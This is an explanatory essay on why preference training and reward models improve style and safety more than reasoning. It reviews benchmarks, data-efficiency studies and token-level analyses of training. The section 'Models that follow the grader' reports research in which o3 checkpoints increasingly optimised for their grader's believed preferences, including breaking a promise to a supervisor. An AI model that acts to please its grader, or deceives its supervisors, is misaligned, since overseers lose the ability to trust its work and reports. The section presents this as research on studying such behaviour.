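Early tests in which reward models chose between two answers were easy to pass without any reasoning, because the answers often came from different models with recognisable styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most categories. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it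 scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

They also wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They tested nearly 40 reward models. The best on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 95.7% of the time on safety, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where guessing gives 50%. In the hard comparisons, its accuracy fell to 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. If every mixed pair in the earlier example were as hard as these mathematics comparisons, choosing answers with this reward model would cut accuracy from 40% to 29.6%.

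The difference in results between safety and mathematics comes partly from how Liu and colleagues built the test. In a safety pair, one answer refuses and the other complies, whereas two mathematics solutions may differ in only one line. Answers in real preference data differ in the same ways, so preference training faces the same problem.

Those figures are now out of date. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by asking for the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of their prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, including 183 on mathematics and science, and they checked the mathematics answers by hand. The table compares an ordinary reward model from 2024, the best reward model in their 2025 ranking, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model they prompted to act as a judge.

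| Test and scorer | Guessing | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 95.7 | 60.6 |
| RewardBench 2: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 93.3 | 62.8 |
| RewardBench 2: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 96.7 | 77.6 |
| RewardBench 2: Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 25 | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The two ordinary reward models are much better at safety than at mathematics, though the gap is smaller for the newer one. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no such gap. It had the highest mathematics score among the top models, while several much smaller reward models scored higher on safety.

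Recognising correct reasoning seems to depend heavily on skill at solving problems. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting points. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a model known for its mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size. The choice of preference data made no consistent difference. A network can learn what raters like from their choices, but it can't learn enough algebra from those choices alone to find an error deep in a long solution.

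The same test suggests that a reward model's accuracy depends on how much work a quality takes to check, and not simply on whether it concerns style or reasoning. The best ordinary reward model scored 98.4% at spotting which answer stayed on topic, but only 66.3% at spotting which one obeyed an exact instruction, such as to avoid the letter u. That is lower than its mathematics score, even though such an instruction concerns only the form of the answer. Checking it means going through the text letter by letter. Multi-step reasoning also takes a lot of work to check.

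### Why one mathematics test gives 97% and another 22%

Reward models that struggle with mathematics on RM-Bench can get almost perfect scores on another benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct solution 96.9% of the time on the mathematics part of the original RewardBench (2024), but only 22% of the time on RewardMATH, a later test with problems from the same subset of MATH.

RewardBench and RewardMATH use the same problems but different answers. In the original RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. People's solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can tell the two apart by style without checking any mathematics. RewardMATH largely removes this clue by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution and comparing it with nine wrong ones from various models.

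Guessing also scores lower on the second test, at 10% compared with 50% on the first. We can roughly compare the two results if we assume that the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width. A reward model that finds the right solution among ten 22% of the time would then choose correctly between two about 66% of the time. That is far below 96.9% and close to the 60.6% that the same model got on RM-Bench.

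Reward models that specialise in mathematics do better. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 96.0% on the old test and 68.5% on RewardMATH. A model that scores individual steps reached 51.3% on RewardMATH, much better than the general reward models, but only 78.5% on the old test, where it did much worse than they did. The old test's terse human solutions may have given it too few steps to score.

### Does a better judge produce a better model?

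If poor judges explain the gap, more accurate ones should close it. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they had the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt and had 113 reward models each pick the best one. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 also picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87, and the benchmark's mathematics score predicted results on GSM8K and MATH well. As in the two-answer example, the judge's accuracy directly affects the result.

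In PPO training with 17 reward models, the link between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the trained model's performance was much weaker. The worst reward models produced worse models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models with nearly the same average over nine tasks, about as good as DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained.

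Liu and colleagues had found a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.55, between a reward model's RM-Bench score and the performance of the model trained with it. That figure is based on only four reward models, on mathematics, code and safety tasks, and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

These results count against the view that judge accuracy explains everything, but they don't refute it. The nine-task average mixes reasoning with other abilities and may hide gains on mathematics alone, and none of the reward models in that 49.8 to 68.5 range was very accurate. Still, a reward model can rank finished answers well and train a model poorly, so judge accuracy is at most part of the explanation.

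### Reward models that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and gives it a numerical score without working anything out first. A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict, so it can redo a calculation. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, built one from QwQ-32B, a model that already reasoned at length. They first rewarded it for choosing the answer marked as better in a preference dataset, then trained it to imitate its own most confident successful analyses, and finally used more reinforcement learning on the pairs it still got wrong.

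ReasonGRM scored 86.3% on RM-Bench, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 70.9%. On the original RewardBench, the ordinary model had scored higher than ReasonGRM, 95.1% to 92.3%. One example from the paper shows the kind of error involved. A user asks how long it takes to become a certified accountant. One reply gives a short, consistent estimate. The other is long and well laid out, but says first that the education takes two to three years and later that it takes about five. ReasonGRM chose the short reply, while QwQ without ReasonGRM's training identified the contradiction but still chose the longer reply because it was more detailed.

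The comparison doesn't prove that writing out an analysis caused the improvement, since the two reward models also differ in size and starting point. QwQ-32B was already a strong judge, scoring 90.4% on the original RewardBench before this training. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) makes a closer comparison between two reward models built on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The version that only gives an immediate score reached 77.7% on RM-Bench, and the one that can also reason first reached 84.5%. On JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of knowledge and logic, the gain was smaller, from 67.0% to 69.3%.

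Ordinary reward models, which give only a score, have also improved. In the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, about 12 points above the best model of 2024. It also beat the small reasoning model by four points on JudgeBench. Better data and stronger starting models seem to have closed much of the gap that written reasoning was supposed to close.

Not every kind of reasoning helps. In one popular method, the judge writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, before comparing the answers. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 67.6% on RewardBench 2 when it simply reasoned about the answers, but 60.6% when it used its own rubrics. Rubrics from another model, DS-V4-Flash, raised this only to 62.5%. The best of these averages is far below the 84.1% that the top ordinary reward model had reached a year earlier, although the two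 averages may not cover the same parts of the test.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. The usual training doesn't discourage this because it rewards only the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes training that also rewards sound analysis, which raised two reward models' scores on JudgeBench by more than 7% compared with rewarding the verdict alone. Rewarding only the analysis led the reward model to write a reasonable argument and then give a verdict that contradicted it.

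Better judges may help explain why preference training improves reasoning more now than it did in 2023, for instance in Apertus 1.5, where a language model scored the answers. A judge that can solve the problem can reward correct solutions even if its instructions mention only helpfulness. The term "preference judgement" would then be a poor guide to what the reward contains, because a hurried rater's verdict carries very different information about correctness from a strong mathematical model's. Recognising correct reasoning remains difficult when the judge can't solve the problem.

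### Models that follow the grader

Wen and colleagues' models may just have repeated whatever earned approval during training. A more capable model could also form beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its answers, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

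To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', the researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals which said that the grader rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users prefer another, such as double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Neither style is better, so if both copies write in the style that their documents attribute to the grader, their beliefs about the grader are determining their choice. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users.

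When the documents set the grader against users or leadership, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. Results changed much less over the run when the documents set users against leadership, so the growing effect was specific to the grader rather than a general tendency to believe documents. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

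Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished, the rate fell to 9%. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%, respectively.

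The grader in the documents was an automatic one for code, and this was not preference training, so the tendency is not limited to human raters. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model will optimise for what looks correct over what is correct when its grader is flawed. They measured coding style and honesty, not errors in long solutions, so extending their argument to mathematical reasoning is an inference. If this holds, a rater or reward model that misses the mistake in step 14 adds noise to the training data and also weakens the incentive to get that step right once the model has learned what its grader overlooks.

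## How much does a model have to learn to change its style or its reasoning?

Weak judges explain only part of the gap, since a reward model can rank answers well and still train a model poorly. Another explanation concerns what the base model learned before preference training. Its training text included many polite letters, numbered lists and refusals, so to turn down the email request, it only has to use one of these ways of writing consistently. The cookie problem needs three correct steps in a row, and harder problems need many more. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step solution without a mistake only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right. If this explanation is correct, a little training is enough to change style, while improving reasoning takes much more than preference data usually provide.

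### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first stated the general idea, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for the later tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, pretraining leaves the model able to write in many ways, and tuning selects one of them. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

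"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, called LIMA, on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a creative-writing forum. The researchers wrote 200 more and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

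Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many forum answers didn't improve its helpfulness, as rated by ChatGPT. Safety also took few examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were harmful or toxic, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but only six of the ten with malicious intent.

This is good evidence about style, but it provides little evidence about capabilities. The evaluation measured what people or another model liked and included no mathematics benchmark. It also compared LIMA with finished products built on other base models, so the win over DaVinci003 doesn't show that SFT is a better method than RLHF.

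### Sorting the mistakes

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the same idea on tasks with known answers. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 of GSM8K's training problems and compared the results with the base model's. The training solutions all have the same layout: a series of sub-questions and answers, a marker, and the final number. GPT-4o checked every wrong answer on the test set separately for layout, arithmetic and reasoning errors, so one answer could have all three.

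Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. Errors also kept falling on questions that combine two facts, such as which government post a certain film's leading actress later held.

The researchers also point out that, in mathematics, total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with formatting errors (0.93). This adds little, because the correlations cover only four amounts of training data and a wrong answer to a word problem will usually contain a reasoning error anyway.

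They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. Preference training with this judge would have pushed a model towards the chattier and much less accurate answers. On the two-fact questions, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

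To describe how scores grow with data, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted the curve $P = aD^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. A smaller $b$ means that extra data help more. Their values of $b$ imply the following relative increase in score for every tenfold increase in data:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
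|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-fact questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Instruction following, with targeted data | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following, with general data | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |

Mathematics gains the most from more data in all three models, as the explanation predicts. Coding doesn't fit the explanation, because it also takes several steps of reasoning but gains less than instruction following in two of the three models. The results for instruction following also depend heavily on the dataset, so the curves reflect the quality of the data as well as the task.

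Their last experiment challenges the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. They trained models on 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's training data ended, then asked questions that required knowing an event and one further fact. After this training, the base model got 37% right, while a copy that had first learned to answer such questions in steps got 55%. All the training was SFT, so the results don't measure what preference training adds.

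### How far a few examples go

Later safety studies agree with LIMA that a small dataset can have a large effect. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe answers 2.75% of the time after training on 600 safety examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for preference data. Three of the four models made most of their safety gains from DPO within the first 2,000 samples, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more. One reason may be that refusals closely resemble one another, so the model has little variety to learn.

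A small dataset can also be enough for hard mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used SFT on 817 worked solutions, and their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They argue that newer base models already contain the mathematical knowledge and only need examples of how to apply it in extended reasoning. They note that Llama 3's pretraining data included about twice as many tokens of mathematical reasoning as Llama 2's had in total.

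The researchers selected the 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, using strong reasoning models to discard the easier ones, so more went into the training than the number suggests. The result still undermines a simple version of the explanation, in which style takes a thousand examples and reasoning takes a hundred thousand. The number of examples needed depends on the base model and on what each example contains.

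### Counting bits instead of examples

An example is a poor unit of measurement, since a long derivation holds far more text than a one-line refusal. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed counting bits. They define a task $T$ as a set of inputs, with probabilities, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program $P$ then has an average score on the task. The task's complexity at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

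$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

A program that solves 90% of word problems would have to contain the rules of English and arithmetic, and would presumably be very long, but it may need only a few instructions if it can use a good model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

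No procedure can always find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some programs put a few worked examples into the prompt. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Others store an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model. The length includes the Python script and any data or weights that come with it, but not standard software libraries. The researchers compress text with the model itself, so text that the model finds predictable takes up few bits. Every length they report is an upper limit, because someone might find a shorter program.

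The researchers tested the pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, which initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bytes are the script itself, judging by the script sizes they list. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph, raised the model to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a few megabytes at most.

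Post-training makes the programs much shorter. A pretrained model can need megabytes or more to reach its best score, but a post-trained model gained little beyond 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Part of this may be practice, because post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for these two benchmarks. Post-training also combined several methods, so the result can't be credited to preference data.

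### Does mathematics need more information than instruction following?

If reasoning takes more information than style, mathematics should need the longer programs. The two models for which Vergara-Browne and colleagues give figures disagree:

| Pretrained model | Length at best GSM8K score | Length at best IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 MB) | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 MB) |
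| SmolLM3 3B | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 GB) | slightly over 10⁷ bits (1.25 MB) |

For Olmo 3 7B, the best program for mathematics was a fifth as long as the one for instruction following. For SmolLM3 it was thousands of times longer, but this figure is probably misleading. Storing SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the best program for mathematics was almost certainly a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The mathematics training data take up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the same training run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length, which would be close to the length for instruction following.

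The comparison is also a limited test of style against reasoning. IFEval's constraints, such as writing only in lower case, are a narrow part of style and don't cover politeness or refusals. GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. The two best scores don't represent equal skill. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that learning grade-school mathematics takes more information than learning to follow instructions.

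An earlier study did find a difference between safety and mathematics. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of the base Llama 2 model, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. They trained it to imitate Llama 2's chat version, whose training had included RLHF. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut unsafe answers to harmful requests from 66% to zero, matching the chat model. On GSM8K, the base model scored 3.7%, the altered model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics.

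Changing the output layer gave the model the style of a worked solution but did not make its addition reliable. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry, costing $204, $160 and $330. The altered model copied the chat model's orderly layout and worked out each cost correctly, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models token by token in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* and also concluded that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

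Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that training the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since on Olmo 3 7B it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason to call only this kind of change superficial. The Llama 2 experiment shows that safety can change at the last step of the network while mathematics needs changes further back. The objection is still fair, because a change further back can be small.

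Reinforcement learning gives the clearest evidence of how small the change can be. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with a check of the final answer. Training adjusted only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which fixed random matrices spread into a change across the whole network. The model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. SFT with 13 trainable numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

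They attribute the difference to what the model has to learn under each method. SFT trains it to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that has no effect on the answer. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong carries at most one bit per answer. Their GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes.

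The model had already been through instruction tuning, and the researchers suggest that it knew the mathematics and that the 26 bytes mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. In another of their tables, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so the rise from 76% may partly reflect formatting. On a set of six mathematics tests that includes AIME, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

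The amount of information therefore can't be the whole reason why preference training helps reasoning less. A verdict on a pair of answers also carries up to one bit, as much as a right-or-wrong check. The difference lies in how much of that bit concerns correctness. Suppose exactly one of two solutions is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. A judge who picks the right one with probability $p$ then provides

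$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which solution is correct. That comes to 0.71 bits for a judge who is right 95% of the time and 0.007 bits for one who is right 55% of the time, a hundredfold difference. For style, where judges are usually accurate, most of each verdict is useful. So the explanation works best in combination with the previous one: even if a model needs only a few kilobytes to reason better, preference verdicts may supply them very slowly.

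### What wrong solutions can teach

If SFT mainly teaches a way of writing, it should still work when the examples are wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models on either the 22,222 solutions with the right final answer or the 25,778 with a wrong one. On five mathematics benchmarks, the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that the correct ones did. The variety of problems hardly mattered either, since many solutions to 500 problems worked about as well as a few solutions to each of 16,000.

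A solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps, and the order of the steps seems to matter more for training than their content. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered solutions. Changing numbers or final answers did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling steps did a lot of harm. Breaking a problem into parts and checking the result are matters of form, but they help a model reach the right answer, unlike a friendly tone.

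In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai tested what happens when reinforcement learning follows SFT on bad examples. They used GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters. They first identified six common errors in the model's own wrong solutions, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these errors into correct training solutions and recalculated everything that followed. In the cookie problem, it might change 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

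The experiment varied the type of error, its position (first or last equation), the share of damaged examples (10% to 100%), and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one undamaged dataset for comparison, this gave 361 versions of the SFT model. Each version was then trained with GRPO on the original problems, with rewards for correct final answers.

After SFT alone, the average pass@2 fell from 43.61% with undamaged data to 13.80% when every example was damaged. After GRPO, it was close to 60% at every level of damage, within half a point of the result with undamaged data. Scores after SFT and after GRPO were almost uncorrelated across versions, which is unsurprising because the later scores varied so little.

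The researchers then replaced the word problems with tiny examples that had little in them besides the layout, such as a sum stating that 655 + 115 = 26. They compared several ways of preparing the model for GRPO:

| Training before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight short examples with correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | 69.30% |

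Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model what a solution looks like, while reinforcement learning taught it reasoning that works. They suggest that long training on full solutions may have limited what the model tried later. But training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so the eight-point difference between the last two rows suggests that incidental factors can change the results considerably.

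The scoring also exaggerates the value of formatting. An answer counted only if it ended in exactly the required format, so a model without SFT could lose marks for a correct solution. With 32 attempts, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and no other starting point beat it by ten points or more. Much of the effect of the early training may therefore have been to make correct, readable answers more frequent. Whether reinforcement learning also mostly does this or adds new ability is a separate dispute.

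The experiment used one small model and one set of grade-school problems. Yu and colleagues' results extend the finding about wrong solutions to models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only for SFT. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to need even less preparation before reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

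## Which parts of a response does each kind of training change?

Better reasoning may take only a few kilobytes of new information, but that information has to change the response in the right places. For the email request, the first few words usually settle whether the model refuses, because once it has written "I can't help with", the rest of the refusal follows easily. In the cookie problem, a model can write a good first line and still get 8 × 12 wrong two lines later. In a long derivation, any of dozens of later choices can ruin the answer.

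This difference suggests a third explanation for the gap. A model can get most of the reward for refusing, or for sounding friendly, by changing how its responses begin. To reason better, it has to make better decisions throughout the response, and those decisions differ from problem to problem.

### Measuring change token by token

To find where training has changed a model, researchers feed the same text to the versions from before and after training and compare the probabilities that they give to the next token at each position. For a prompt $x$ and a response whose tokens before position $k$ are $y_{<k}$, the KL divergence at that position is

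$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a reply to the email request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The base model gives "Sorry" a 10% chance and the trained model gives it 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If both models make the same predictions once "Sorry" is on the page, the divergence at the next position is zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, average $D_k$ over all responses that are long enough to have a position $k$, which gives a curve from the start of a response to its end.

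*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) also used a simpler measure, which was how the base model ranked each token in the chat model's answers. Across answers to 1,000 general instructions from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that shifted most were words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The KL divergence between the two models also shrank as the answers went on.

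Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the base model was given the chat model's earlier words at every position, so it might not have produced the same answer alone. Two models trained only with SFT showed much the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

### How far safety training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. For both models, the KL divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When the chat models wrote their own responses to these instructions, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable"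 96.7% of the time. Safety training that changes so little of a response is fragile. Both chat models had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced the pattern.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that this happens because early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive a training signal from more of the loss. The paper applies this argument to SFT, RLHF and DPO. It can't be the whole reason, though, because some safety training changes much later parts of the response.

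Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. GPT-4o graded each response on four points: whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The sum of these grades was the reward for GRPO. The rewards come from a language model's judgement rather than an automatic check, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. The KL divergence from the original model stayed high through the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but stayed low on general prompts.

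Much of this depth seems to come from the reward. On a test that grades the reasoning and the final answer separately, the original 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time and sound reasoning 24.6% of the time. GRPO with a single reward for safe responses raised safe answers to 98.8% but sound reasoning only to 27.3%. With the four-part reward, the rate of safe answers was almost the same, but sound reasoning rose to 77.9%. Removing only the part that rewards assessing the risk cut the combined score on this test from 78.0 to 52.1.

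*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a similar spread of divergence in a model that writes an assessment before deciding whether to refuse. The divergence extends over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave one copy of a small reasoning model safety instructions and compared its predictions with the plain model's on 500 harmful requests. The two differed most within the first ten tokens, at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about the thirtieth. They therefore trained the plain model to match the instructed copy token by token on the plain model's own responses, which concentrates the correction near the start instead of spreading it out. Their measurement shows where a safety instruction changes a model's predictions, and preference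 training may change them elsewhere. But even in a reasoning model, an early correction can contribute much of the change needed to produce a refusal.

### What an early correction does for a solution

The earlier figure of 36% for a 20-step solution comes from a simple formula. If a model gets each of $N$ steps wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the errors are independent, and the answer is right only when every step is right, the chance of a right answer is

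$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. The middle column of this table shows what happens if training makes the first step perfect and leaves the others alone.

| Steps | Every step 95% reliable | First step perfect, the rest 95% | Every step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 81.8% |
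| 50 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 60.5% |

Fixing the first step helps noticeably on a problem as short as the cookie one. On a 20-step solution, it raises the chance of getting every step right by two percentage points, while a four-point improvement in accuracy at every step raises it by 46.

The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that can notice and repair its errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that it holds exactly for independent errors in a single line of reasoning without self-correction. If a model errs in 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five errors before they do any damage, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes 20 steps correctly 81.8% of the time.

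The formula works even less well for single tokens. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 1,000-token solution would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts, yet models often write correct solutions of that length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, suggest that only a few tokens carry much risk. They replace the formula with

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

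where $n$ is the number of tokens, $k$ is the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for all the others. If a 1,000-token solution has 40 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other tokens never go wrong, it succeeds 66.9% of the time. This is an argument built from other people's results, and nobody has measured the three unknown quantities together on one benchmark. Its estimate that about 9% of tokens are key comes from ordinary text, not mathematics. Experiments that swap tokens between two models give more direct evidence.

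### Swapping tokens between two models

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to measure how much the predictions differed at each position in the trained models' answers to AIME problems. Predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which permits larger changes. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly at the end, but in individual responses large changes occurred throughout. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions.

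The team then let the base model write the solutions but used a trained model's token wherever the two diverged strongly. With about 38 such swaps per response, under 4% of the tokens, the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.2% to over 25%, which matched the SimpleRL model. Matching the stronger DAPO model, at about 44%, required about 280 swaps. Accuracy climbed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gain didn't depend on one or two crucial words. Conversely, putting an average of 29 base-model tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's responses removed its whole advantage.

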